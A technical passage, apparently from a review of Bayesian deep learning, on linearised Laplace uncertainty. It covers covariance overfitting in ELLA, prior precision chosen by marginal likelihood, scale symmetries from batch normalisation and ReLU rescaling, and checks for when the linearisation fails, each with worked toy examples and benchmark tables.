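The experiment used four residual networks (ResNets), a standard type of image classifier, with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. All four had already been trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Deng and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and computed the posterior covariance from random subsets of the training images. As the subsets grew, the NLL on test images first fell and then rose. Deng and colleagues report these results only as plots.

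A full covariance is out of reach for these networks, so they tested two approximations. Their own method, ELLA, lets the weights vary in only 20 directions. To find them, it draws 2,000 random pairs of an image and a class, computes the neural tangent kernel between all the pairs, and takes the 20 leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. (Estimating a large kernel matrix from a sample like this is called a Nyström approximation.) Each eigenvector gives one direction in weight space, to which the network's outputs are especially sensitive. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, the covariance of the logits at input $x$ is

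$$J(x)V\,\big(V^{\top}GV+\delta I\big)^{-1}V^{\top}J(x)^{\top}.$$

The other approximation was a last-layer posterior, which in these networks covers 650 weights. It showed the V too.

### Why more data brings the overconfidence back

The mean logits are the same for every subset, so the change in NLL must come from the covariance. Its inverse is $G+\delta I$. Each training image adds one term, $J(x_n)^{\top}\Lambda_n J(x_n)$, to $G$, and no such term has a negative eigenvalue. At a fixed $\delta$, the logit variance at any input can therefore fall or stay the same as the number of images $N$ grows, but never rise. In a direction that most images help to determine, it falls roughly as $1/N$. Once it is close to zero, the averaged probabilities are simply the trained network's own. (Memorised examples add very little, which probably helped Laplace-LoRA to keep its variance.)

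An invented example with one uncertain weight produces the same V. Suppose a two-class network gives every image a logit of 4 or −4, which is 98.2% confidence in one of the classes. It is right on 98.2% of the training images but on only 90% of new ones. Let the weight $w$ multiply every logit, with $w^* = 1$ and a prior precision of 0.1. The Jacobian is then 4 or −4, so each training image adds $16 \times 0.982 \times 0.018 = 0.283$ to the precision of $w$, and the variance of every logit is

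$$v = \frac{16}{0.1 + 0.283N}.$$

The probit approximation turns this variance into a confidence.

| Training images in the posterior | Standard deviation of the logit | Confidence | NLL on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 62% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 97% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 98.1% | 0.41 |
| no limit | 0 | 98.2% | 0.42 |

With no images, the predictions are far too uncertain. With ten, the confidence happens to match the accuracy on new images. With more, the confidence rises back to the trained network's 98.2%. The best number of images is tiny because there is only one weight and every image helps to determine it.

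The NLL on the right-hand side of the V levels off at the trained network's NLL. Overfitting of this kind can erase all of the linearised predictive's improvement over the trained network, but it can't make the predictive worse than the network.

### Misspecification or reused data?

Deng and colleagues attribute this to model misspecification. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights reproduces the real distribution of the data. With more data, its posterior still narrows around the best available setting, because the posterior variance measures uncertainty about which setting is best, not how poor that setting is. Suppose a regression model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the real one is 4. Once the uncertainty about the weights has gone, its error bars are half as wide as they should be, even if its mean is perfect. Some remaining uncertainty about the weights would have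 compensated for the wrong noise level.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The one-weight example produces a V without any misspecification, since setting $w = 0.55$ would give 90% confidence, which is exactly right for new images. The posterior closes in on $w = 1$ instead because the data are used twice. The logits come from a network trained on the same images that the posterior is fitted to, and 98.2% confidence is justified on those images.

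The example also shows that the double use does its harm through the posterior's centre. The labels enter the covariance formula only through the trained weights, so computing the covariance from fresh images would not by itself widen the posterior. Fresh labels would help by moving the centre to $w = 0.55$, but linearised Laplace keeps the centre at the trained weights. In the example, the variance that remains after ten images is useful because it compensates for an overconfident mean.

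This helps to reconcile the V with the observation by Antorán Cabiscol that reusing the data does not seem to make linearised error bars too narrow. Antorán Cabiscol contrasts linearised Laplace with deep kernel learning, which does overfit. In that method, a network supplies the features for a Gaussian process, and training chooses the features to maximise the marginal likelihood. For targets $y$ and a matrix $K$ of covariances between the training inputs, this is

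$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y - \tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma^2I) + \text{constant}.$$

A flexible network can increase the second term by making the training inputs look almost alike, which leaves little posterior uncertainty. Ordinary training has no such term, so it does not push the Jacobians towards features that narrow the error bars. Antorán Cabiscol sees this as the reason the Jacobian features do not fit the training targets perfectly.

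The argument covers only the variance, so the mean can still be overconfident. Ordinary cross-entropy training could have produced the network in the one-weight example, and the network's predictive still becomes overconfident. In classification, the probabilities depend on both the mean and the variance of the logits, so a variance that is correct for the linear model can still be too small to give good predictions.

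To separate the two diagnoses, one could train a network on half of the images and fit the linearised model, including its mean, to the other half. Double use of the data would be the better explanation if the V disappeared, and misspecification would be if it remained.

### Could a better prior precision prevent it?

A badly chosen prior precision is another possible cause. Antorán Cabiscol warns that the prior and likelihood implied by the training loss often give miscalibrated uncertainty, and that tuning them can help a great deal. ELLA takes its prior from the training loss, with variance $1/(N\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight decay. The published code, *ELLA* by thudzj, sets this variance to 0.04 for the four ResNets. This is a prior precision of 25, which matches 50,000 images and a weight decay of 0.0005.

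It is unclear whether $N$ in this formula stayed at 50,000 or changed with the subset. If it changed, the whole inverse covariance would grow in proportion to $N$, and the variance would shrink even in directions that the data don't determine. In either case the predictive would return to that of the trained network, but the left-hand side of the V would look different.

For the last-layer posterior, Deng and colleagues plotted the curves with a fixed prior precision and again with a value chosen by marginal likelihood. Tuning the prior precision reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it. They suggest that this reduction may be why nobody had reported the problem before.

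The one-weight example shows why tuning the prior precision $\delta$ has a limited effect. The best NLL on new images requires a total precision of about 2.7, but 100 training images already contribute 28, so $\delta$ would have to be negative. Lowering $\delta$ widens the posterior only in directions where the data contribute little. Tuning by marginal likelihood is further limited because it relies on the fit to the training images, where the network's confidence looks justified.

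Choosing the prior precision on validation data might have worked better, as it did for the last-layer method on fine-tuned language models, where memorised examples contributed little curvature. Deng and colleagues' curves do not include this option.

### Stopping early

They prefer to stop adding data early. ELLA builds its covariance in one pass over the training set, so one can check the NLL on validation images during that pass and stop when it starts to rise. Without a validation set, they suggest using strongly distorted copies of some training images. Stopping early also saves computation on large datasets.

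Early stopping is close to a better-known technique. After $n$ of $N$ randomly ordered images, the data's contribution to the inverse covariance is on average $\frac{n}{N}G$. This is what one would get from the whole dataset with the posterior

$$p_n(\theta) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{n/N}\,p(\theta),$$

known as a tempered posterior. Tuning the exponent directly would have nearly the same effect and would not depend on which images came first. The method based on generalised Laplace active subspaces, which divides the data's contribution by the number of training examples, amounts to an exponent of $1/N$. In each case the posterior's width depends on what works on held-out data or on a rule chosen in advance.

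Immer and colleagues raised the prior precision to cancel the extra variance that comes from using only some of the images, whereas Deng and colleagues kept that variance because it helped. Both groups used held-out images to set the final width.

The next table gives Deng and colleagues' benchmark scores on CIFAR-10 for the smallest and largest networks. The ELLA posteriors were probably fitted with early stopping, since the published commands for these networks set a "search frequency" of 1,000. The three other Laplace methods used a tuned prior precision. Variational fine-tuning continues training from the same network, adjusting the mean of every weight and learning an independent variance for each.

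| Method | ResNet-20: NLL | ECE | ResNet-56: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.282 | 0.039 | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| ELLA | 0.233 | 0.009 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.269 | 0.034 | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| All layers, KFAC | 0.852 | 0.467 | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| All layers, diagonal | 0.728 | 0.404 | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| Variational fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.016 | 0.188 | 0.016 |

ELLA is much better calibrated than the trained network, and its accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the network's. But if fitting was stopped early, one number was tuned on held-out NLL, as in temperature scaling, which the comparison leaves out. On ImageNet the gains in NLL were small. For a 50-layer ResNet, NLL fell from 0.962 to 0.948 and ECE from 0.037 to 0.018.

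Variational fine-tuning matches ELLA's NLL on CIFAR-10 and beats it on all three ImageNet ResNets. On the smallest, its NLL is 1.218, compared with 1.243 for ELLA. Deng and colleagues suggest that the trained ImageNet networks may be at a sharp peak of the posterior, so that the mean needs adjusting as well. This is consistent with an overconfident mean being part of the problem, although the two methods differ in other ways.

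### Which covariance overfits?

Deng and colleagues extend their finding to linearised Laplace in general, but both posteriors they tested leave out most of the weight uncertainty. ELLA keeps the 20 directions that affect the outputs most, which the data also determine quickly, and gives all others zero variance. A posterior over all the weights would keep a variance of nearly $1/\delta$ in every direction with negligible curvature, however many images it used. With the same prior precision, ELLA's variance can never exceed that of the full linearised predictive, for the same reason as with subnetworks. The full version might therefore overfit only with many more images, or not at all.

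Using more directions lowered ELLA's NLL on ResNet-20, from 0.267 with 4 directions to 0.238 with 16, 0.231 with 32 and 0.230 with 128. The small change after 32 suggests that the next hundred or so directions add little, but nearly all of the network's roughly 270,000 directions remain untested.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the difference between ELLA's covariance and the exact one is at most the prior variance $1/\delta$ plus a term that shrinks as the sample of image–class pairs grows. This bound cannot settle the question, because both covariances have eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\delta$, so their difference can never be larger than $1/\delta$.

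The posteriors over all layers in the table are underconfident instead. With KFAC, the 56-layer network was right on 89.8% of test images with an average confidence of only about 32%. Deng and colleagues say the reasons are unclear. Fitting this posterior to more data would probably help, since its variance is far too large. On the same network and the full training set, the last-layer posterior is still overconfident, while the KFAC posterior is extremely underconfident. Whether the linearised predictive overfits therefore depends heavily on which weight directions the covariance includes, and the V-shaped curves are evidence only about covariances that include few directions.

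## Batch normalisation and rescaled weights: uncertainty that depends on how the network is written

The width of linearised error bars depends heavily on the prior precision $\delta$. In weight directions that the data leave undetermined, the posterior variance is $1/\delta$, so a value of $\delta$ four times too small doubles the standard deviation there. The usual way to choose $\delta$ without validation data is by marginal likelihood, which depends on the size of the trained weights. That size is partly arbitrary, because many networks can have larger or smaller weights and still compute exactly the same function.

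### How the marginal likelihood sets the width

With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the GGN, the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(D \mid \delta) \approx \log p(D \mid \theta^*) \;-\; \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \;-\; \frac12\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\delta}\Big).$$

The first term measures the fit to the training data and does not change with $\delta$ after training. The middle term penalises weights that are large relative to the prior's width, so it favours a small $\delta$ (a wide prior).

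The sum at the end favours a large $\delta$. In direction $i$, the prior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ and the posterior one of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i+\delta}$. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) calls the ratio of posterior to prior width the Occam factor, and the sum adds up the logarithms of these ratios. If the data shrink the standard deviation tenfold in one direction, the log marginal likelihood falls by 2.3. This penalty arises because a wide prior puts most of its probability on weights that fit the data badly, so the data are improbable under it.

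The two terms balance at $\delta = d_{\text{eff}}/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, the value already given for fine-tuned language models. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$, the sum of $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\delta)$ over all directions, is roughly the number of weight directions that the data determine. Null-space directions have $\lambda_i = 0$ and add nothing to the Occam factor. The uncertainty that the marginal likelihood assigns to them therefore depends on how many other directions the data determine and on the overall size of the weights.

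Lotfi and colleagues warn that the marginal likelihood does not measure how well a model predicts new data. It equals the probability of the first training example under the prior, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A very wide prior gives the early examples low probability, even if a few more would correct it, so selecting by marginal likelihood can rule out a prior whose posterior predicts well. Lotfi and colleagues consider the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood poorly suited to choosing hyperparameters in modern deep learning.

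Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) report more favourable results in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*. Their estimate matched or beat cross-validation on a range of benchmarks, and among about 40 networks per dataset, those with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test data. The two verdicts could both be right, because a criterion can rank networks well on average and still choose a poor $\delta$ for a particular network.

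### When training stops short of a minimum

The formula assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised training loss, but they seldom do so exactly. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, argue that linearised Laplace works poorly with normalisation layers and with training on small random batches.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights where training stopped and $\bar\theta$ the linearised model's own best weights. The usual formula uses the fit and the norm of $\theta_0$. Antorán and colleagues recommend using those of $\bar\theta$ instead. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, a later paper from the same group, follows this advice as follows:

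1. Linearise the trained network at $\theta_0$ and keep that point fixed.
2. Find the weights $\bar\theta$ that minimise the linearised model's regularised loss under the current $\delta$.
3. Set $\delta = d_{\text{eff}}/\lVert\bar\theta\rVert^2$, and repeat the second and third steps until $\delta$ settles.
4. Predict with the trained network's output as the mean and the linearised variance as the error bar.

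The curvature $\Lambda_n$ of the loss also comes from the trained network's predictions, which avoids recomputing it every time $\delta$ changes.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weight directions. The data strongly determine ten of them, and the best weight along each is 1. In the other 990, training has left the weights at their random starting values, typically about 0.3 in size. The squared norm of the trained weights is about $10 + 990\times0.09 = 99$, so the usual formula gives $\delta \approx 0.1$. But non-zero weights in the undetermined directions don't improve the linearised model's fit, so its optimum sets them to zero. Its squared norm is then about 10 and its $\delta$ about 1. Without the correction, the usual formula would make the error bars about three times too wide wherever those 990 directions dominate.

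Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, prove that for regression the usual formula gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the linearised model. The bound is too low by $\frac12 g^{\top}\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss at $\theta_0$. This gap is zero at a minimum of the loss. Elsewhere it changes with $\delta$, so the $\delta$ that maximises the bound can differ from the one that maximises the marginal likelihood.

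Their paper concerns online methods, which update $\delta$ during training. MacKay's original procedure retrained the network from scratch after each update, which would take too much computation for a large network. Immer, Bauer and colleagues instead alternate between ordinary training and steps that increase the marginal likelihood. Their method therefore uses the formula long before training has converged, when it is least justified.

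Lin and colleagues tested the online method on five small UCI regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. During training, the network's weights and the linearised model's optimum came to have nearly the same distribution, which did not happen with a fixed $\delta$. The online method gave the best test log-likelihood or a close second on every dataset. Networks with a fixed $\delta$ and validation-based early stopping were competitive on only one.

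Most of that gain came from more accurate mean predictions. Here the marginal likelihood of a linearised model reduces overfitting in the ordinary sense, because $\delta$ also sets the weight decay and therefore affects the trained network. Choosing $\delta$ after training can change only the error bars. One reason for caution is that the marginal likelihood peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point.

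Surprisingly, including the correction at every step did not help. It performed about as well as the usual formula on three datasets and worst of all the methods on the other two. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes in $\delta$, which made training unstable. The correction matters most when linearised Laplace is applied to an already trained network.

### Normalisation layers

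Batch normalisation rescales the input to each hidden unit so that it has mean zero and variance one over a batch of training examples. If someone multiplies the weights $w$ just before such a layer by $k$, the layer divides by $k$ again and the network's output stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). But the derivatives change. A weight that is ten times as large has to move ten times as far to have the same effect, so

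$$f(x, kw) = f(x, w), \qquad J(x, kw) = \tfrac1k\,J(x, w).$$

The corresponding block of the GGN shrinks by a factor of $k^2$, while the prior term $\delta I$ stays the same. The linearised error bars can therefore change with $k$ even though the network's predictions do not.

Weight decay cannot determine the scale of $w$, because shrinking $w$ always reduces the penalty and never changes the fit. The regularised loss therefore has no minimum at any non-zero $w$, so a MAP estimate does not exist. The scale depends on where training stopped.

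If all the weights had the same arbitrary scale $k$, choosing $\delta$ by marginal likelihood would cancel it. The corrected marginal likelihood depends only on the product $\delta k^2$, so when the weights grow by a factor of $k$, the best $\delta$ falls by a factor of $k^2$ and the error bars stay the same. But a single $\delta$ cannot cancel the scales of several groups of weights if those scales differ.

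Suppose a network has two groups of weights, one before a normalisation layer and one in the last layer. In each group, the data determine one direction, with a curvature of 100 and a best weight of 1, and leave another undetermined. The output at a new input depends equally on the two undetermined directions. The table shows how the output variance at that input changes when the normalised weights are rescaled and $\delta$ is chosen again using the marginal likelihood.

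| Scale $k$ of the normalised weights | Shared $\delta$ | Variance with a shared $\delta$ | Variance with separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 51.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 51.5 | 2.0 |

At $k = 0.1$, the normalised group has a large Jacobian, and $\delta$ rises too little to compensate because the last layer's weights dominate the norm. At $k = 10$, the large normalised weights lower $\delta$, which makes the last layer far too uncertain. Either rescaling multiplies the standard deviation by five but leaves the predictions unchanged.

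To remedy this, Antorán and colleagues give each normalised layer its own prior precision, which can then adjust to that layer's scale, as in the last column. They tested their recommendations on fully connected and convolutional networks, residual networks with and without normalisation layers, autoencoders and transformers. According to Lin and colleagues, the tests showed that using the ordinary formula away from a minimum makes the choice of hyperparameters much worse.

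*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* tried separate precisions on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The precisions had not converged after 15 updates and kept growing in every layer except the last. The last layer's features were enough to predict the training labels, so maximising the marginal likelihood gradually removed the uncertainty from all the other layers. In the limit, the posterior over the whole network becomes a last-layer posterior, which may be worse at revealing unfamiliar inputs.

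### One precision, scaled for every weight

The same paper proposes a simpler fix, the diagonal g-prior. It gives weight $i$ a prior precision of $\delta G_{ii}$, where $G_{ii}$ is that weight's diagonal entry in the GGN. Multiplying a layer's weights by $k$ divides their entries $G_{ii}$, and therefore their prior precisions, by $k^2$, so a single $\delta$ is enough for the whole network. However, a weight that barely affects the training predictions gets a very large prior variance, so if the prediction for a new input depends on that weight, its error bar could be very large too.

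The paper's main contribution is a way to do these calculations for large networks without storing a covariance matrix. The method draws random weights from the prior and random noise for the targets, then fits the linear model to the noise while penalising distance from the random weights. The minimiser of this loss has exactly the posterior's Gaussian distribution, but centred at zero. Averaging $\zeta^{\top}G\zeta$ over these samples $\zeta$ estimates $d_{\text{eff}}$, which gives the next value of $\delta$.

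For a residual network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-100, the method had an NLL of 1.07, compared with 1.40 for the trained network, 1.12 for linearised Laplace with KFAC and 0.90 for an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, with 25 million weights, the method only lowered the NLL from 0.936 to 0.924, compared with 0.815 for the ensemble. Each update of $\delta$ took about 26 hours there, and $\delta$ was still falling after six updates. Setting it by hand to a value ten times smaller gave an NLL of 0.917.

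KFAC did much worse than the trained network on ImageNet, with an NLL of 1.449 or 1.493 depending on how the prior precision was set. The precisions selected using the marginal likelihood, one for each layer, were very small, which made the predictions underconfident. The researchers attribute this to errors in KFAC's estimate of the determinant. In the small MNIST network, KFAC also gave a different $\delta$ from the exact method, and the updates diverged with a diagonal covariance.

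These results may explain the extreme underconfidence that Deng and colleagues saw with KFAC in residual networks on CIFAR-10. Such networks normally use batch normalisation, so a shared prior precision, a biased determinant or both could have made the posterior far too wide, though nobody has tested this on those networks.

### The same ReLU unit with different weights

Every ReLU network without normalisation layers has the same rescaling symmetry as the two-weight network that Roy and colleagues used. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Shivam Pal and Piyush Rai study how this symmetry affects the choice of $\delta$.

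Their example is the same two-weight network, written as $f(x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, in a regression problem with positive $a$, $c$ and training inputs. Let $q = a^2+c^2$, and let $\kappa$ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. The GGN has a single positive eigenvalue, $\kappa q$, so the marginal likelihood depends on $\delta$ through

$$\frac12\log\frac{\delta}{\kappa q+\delta} - \frac{\delta q}{2}.$$

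Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta(\kappa q+\delta) = \kappa$, and hence

$$\delta = \frac{-\kappa q+\sqrt{\kappa^2q^2+4\kappa}}{2}, \qquad v(1) = \frac{q}{\kappa q+\delta},$$

where $v(1)$ is the linearised variance at $x = 1$, without the noise.

With $\kappa = 1$ and $a = c = 1$, $q$ is 2, the selected precision is 0.414 and the variance is 0.83. The weights $a = 2$, $c = 0.5$ give the same function, but $q$ is 4.25, the precision is 0.224 and the variance is 0.95. If $\delta$ had stayed at 0.414, the variance would have been 0.91, so choosing $\delta$ again makes the discrepancy larger. This happens because a larger norm lowers the precision selected by the marginal likelihood, which widens the prior.

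The effect is mild here because the data limit the variance at $x = 1$ to $1/\kappa$, however unbalanced the weights are. The variance has no such limit in directions that the data don't constrain.

Part of the problem in this example comes from using the formula away from a minimum. Weight decay with the same $\delta$ would favour $a = c$, where $q$ is smallest, so the weights $a = 2$, $c = 0.5$ cannot be a MAP estimate. If the targets lie exactly on $y = x$, the corrected procedure of Antorán and colleagues selects a precision of 0.67 for the balanced weights and 1.42 for the unbalanced ones, and the variance is 0.75 in both cases. A single $\delta$ can therefore compensate for the rescaling of one unit, but it fails when many units have different scales, for the same reason as with normalised layers.

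### A canonical form

Pal and Rai work out how the prior must change for the result to stay the same. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors, so that the new weights are $D\theta$. The Jacobian becomes $JD^{-1}$ and the GGN becomes $D^{-1}GD^{-1}$. If the prior precision matrix $S$ changes in the same way, to $D^{-1}SD^{-1}$, the posterior covariance becomes $D\Sigma D$, and

$$(JD^{-1})(D\Sigma D)(JD^{-1})^{\top} = J\Sigma J^{\top}.$$

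The error bars are then identical. The usual prior violates this condition because $\delta I$ stays the same whatever the weights are.

To satisfy it, Pal and Rai first rewrite the network in a standard form. For each hidden unit, let $s$ be the norm of its incoming weights and bias, and $t$ the norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling changes $s$ and $t$ but not their product. They choose a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and rescale every unit until

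$$s^{1-\gamma} = t^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the incoming weights have norm 1, with $\gamma = 1$ the outgoing weights do, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the two norms are equal. Rescaling one unit also changes the weights of units in adjacent layers, so the algorithm sweeps through the network repeatedly. It always converged within 200 sweeps in their experiments, but they have no general proof of convergence.

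They then put the usual prior $\delta I$ on the rewritten weights. This is equivalent to giving each original weight a prior precision of $\delta$ divided by the square of its rescaling factor. They prove that the marginal likelihood, the selected $\delta$ and the linearised predictive no longer depend on which version of the network one starts from. The result also holds for KFAC.

### Does the scale matter in practice?

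Pal and Rai first trained a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST and made 20 rescaled copies with the same outputs. With a diagonal covariance, the selected $\delta$ varied by a factor of four between copies, and the predicted probability of a class for the same image varied by up to 26 percentage points. The canonical form removed this variation, apart from rounding errors.

Average scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.0045 in NLL, about half the standard deviation from retraining the network with a new random seed. Retraining also hardly changed the selected $\delta$. Ordinary training evidently ended at nearly the same scale every time, so the random rescalings exaggerate the variation a practitioner would see.

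A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence of a practical problem, because Pal and Rai used its trained weights unchanged. The network had no normalisation layers and was trained with very weak weight decay. The table shows linearised predictions from a KFAC posterior over all layers, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average confidence | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
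| As trained | 77.4% | 52.6% | 0.877 | 0.248 |
| Canonical form | 77.3% | 64.3% | 0.734 | 0.130 |

Rewriting the network removed nearly half of the calibration error without changing the function it computes. The rest remained, so poor scaling cannot be the only cause of the underconfidence. Pal and Rai do not report the plain network's NLL, so the experiment does not show whether the improved predictive has a lower NLL.

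Their tests on CIFAR-100 do include that comparison, using a last-layer posterior for residual networks. For a 50-layer network, linearised Laplace reduced average confidence from 90.0% to 81.3%, where accuracy was 78.7%, and lowered the NLL from 0.880 to 0.759. The canonical form made no difference, because the trained weights were already close to it. Randomly rescaling the channels that feed the last layer raised the standard method's NLL to 1.036, worse than the plain network's.

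Scale can also change which network has the higher marginal likelihood. Two networks for CIFAR-10 had hidden layers of 64 and 128 units respectively, and in canonical form the smaller had the higher marginal likelihood. When the smaller network was rescaled strongly and the larger one only slightly, the ranking reversed in all 400 comparisons, although neither network's predictions had changed.

### What the prior has to do

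Linearised error bars are trustworthy only if the prior scales with the weights, or if training has fixed the scale of the weights in a way that matches the prior. Exact training with weight decay fixes the scale in this way for ReLU units, but it cannot do so for weights before a normalisation layer.

The canonical form doesn't cover normalisation layers either, and Pal and Rai leave that extension to future work. The diagonal g-prior seems to cover both cases. It meets Pal and Rai's condition exactly, because the diagonal of $D^{-1}GD^{-1}$ is the diagonal of $G$ divided by the squared rescaling factors. They cite earlier work on the g-prior but do not compare the g-prior with their method, which would be the natural next step.

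Invariance does not guarantee calibration. Each $\gamma$ gives error bars that do not depend on how the network is written, but different values of $\gamma$ give different error bars. On FashionMNIST, the ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.056 across the values tried. Selecting $\gamma$ by marginal likelihood gave $\gamma = 0.25$, which also had the lowest test NLL of the five values, so in this case the marginal likelihood was a good way to choose $\gamma$ once the arbitrary scale no longer affected it.

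## Strongly curved networks: how to tell when the linearisation is poor

A well-scaled prior gives the posterior a sensible width, but linearisation can still be inaccurate if the network's outputs curve strongly over the range of weights that the posterior covers. A mildly curved network with a wide posterior can therefore be approximated worse than a sharply curved one whose posterior is narrow enough to make the curvature harmless.

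### The terms that linearisation drops

Write $d = \theta - \theta^*$ for the change in the weights, and $H_f$ for the Hessian of one network output at input $x$ (not of the loss). To second order,

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)\,d + \tfrac12\, d^{\top}H_f\,d.$$

Linearisation drops the last term. If $d$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the quadratic form $d^{\top}H_f d$ has mean $\mathrm{tr}(H_f\Sigma)$ and variance $2\,\mathrm{tr}((H_f\Sigma)^2)$. Its covariance with $J(x)\,d$ is zero, because the third moments of a centred Gaussian vanish. So

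$$\text{mean} \approx f(x,\theta^*) + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_f\Sigma), \qquad \text{variance} \approx J(x)\Sigma J(x)^{\top} + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}\big((H_f\Sigma)^2\big).$$

For the toy model $w^2\tanh(x)$ these formulas are exact, and they give the 25% error in the sampled mean.

In the simplified tanh classifier with one uncertain weight, the logit at $x = 1$ is $5\tanh(w)$. At $w = 1$, its first derivative is 2.10 and its second is −3.20. With a posterior standard deviation of 1, the second-order term shifts the mean by −1.60 and adds 5.1 to the variance, which is more than the linearised variance of 4.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it shifts the mean by only −0.016 and adds 0.0005 to the variance. The table compares these approximations with numerical integration over the same Gaussian.

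| Standard deviation of $w$ | Quantity | Linearised | With second-order terms | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean | 3.81 | 2.21 | 2.75 |
| 1 | variance | 4.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | mean | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.1 | variance | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Large second-order terms are a good warning that the linearisation is poor, but using them as a correction overshoots both the mean and the variance. Including the third derivative would raise the variance to 16.

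These terms can also be small when the linearisation is poor. At $x = 3$ the logit is $5\tanh(3w)$, which is almost flat at $w = 1$. With a standard deviation of 1, the formulas give a shift of −0.44 and an added variance of 0.39. The true shift is about −1.7 and the true variance about 10, because some draws of $w$ fall on the other side of the step.

In a large network, one can estimate $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_f\Sigma)$ without storing $H_f$ by averaging $\tfrac12 d^{\top}H_fd$ over random draws of $d$. Comparing the outputs of the network and its linear version on the same draws is simpler and safer. This comparison also includes the higher-order terms and requires no labels.

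### Curvature that depends on the coordinates

Statisticians had the same problem with nonlinear regression. In *Relative Curvature Measures of Nonlinearity* (1980), Douglas Bates and Donald Watts stacked a model's outputs at all the training inputs into one vector and studied how it moves as the parameters change. A change in direction $h$ gives the vector a velocity $Jh$ and an acceleration $a_h$, whose entries are $h^{\top}H_f(x_n)\,h$. The curvature in that direction is

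$$\frac{\lVert a_h\rVert}{\lVert Jh\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the curvature by a typical distance the output vector moves gives a number without units. In the tanh example, the curvature is $3.20/2.10^2 = 0.73$ and the linearised output has a standard deviation of 2.10. Half their product is 0.76, which is the mean shift of 1.60 measured in linearised standard deviations.

Bates and Watts split the acceleration into two parts. The part perpendicular to every possible velocity is intrinsic curvature, which doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised. The rest is parameter-effects curvature, which reparameterisation can remove. In the regression problems they examined, parameter-effects curvature was usually larger.

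If an overparameterised network's Jacobian has as many independent rows as there are training outputs, the output vector can move in any direction, so the intrinsic curvature at the training inputs is zero. In null-space directions the velocity is zero, so the ratio is infinite unless the acceleration is also zero. A large gap between a network and its tangent may therefore come from how the weights describe the function rather than from the set of functions available. For example, the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ is strongly curved in $w_1$ and $w_2$ but linear in the single coordinate $u = w_1w_2$.

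### Kinks that second derivatives miss

Second derivatives are misleading for ReLU networks. For example, the single unit $\max(0,w)$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, so both second-order terms are zero in every row of this table, which uses a posterior standard deviation of 1.

| Trained weight | Linearised mean | Linearised standard deviation | Exact mean | Exact standard deviation |
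|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the last row the unit is switched off, and the linearised version is certain that it stays off.

The same happens in whole networks of fully connected or convolutional ReLU layers. The output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the diagonal of $H_f$ is zero almost everywhere. With a diagonal covariance, $\mathrm{tr}(H_f\Sigma)$ is then zero however badly the linearisation fails. Comparing outputs on random draws avoids this.

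*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that linearising a ReLU gives the best Gaussian approximation to its output in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The best approximation by this measure can still be poor. For the unit with weight −0.1, it is a spike at zero, because 54% of draws land exactly there, but the spike has the wrong mean and no spread.

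### Poor compared with what?

All these checks compare the linearised predictive with the sampled one, not with the exact predictive, which averages the network over the true posterior. A linearised predictive can be close to the exact predictive even when it is far from the sampled one, as with the two-weight tanh classifier.

Linearised and sampled predictions can also agree when both are wrong. Suppose two separate regions of weight space fit the data equally well but give different predictions at new inputs, and a narrow Gaussian covers only one region. The network is nearly linear in its weights across that Gaussian, so the two methods agree, but both miss half of the exact predictive distribution.

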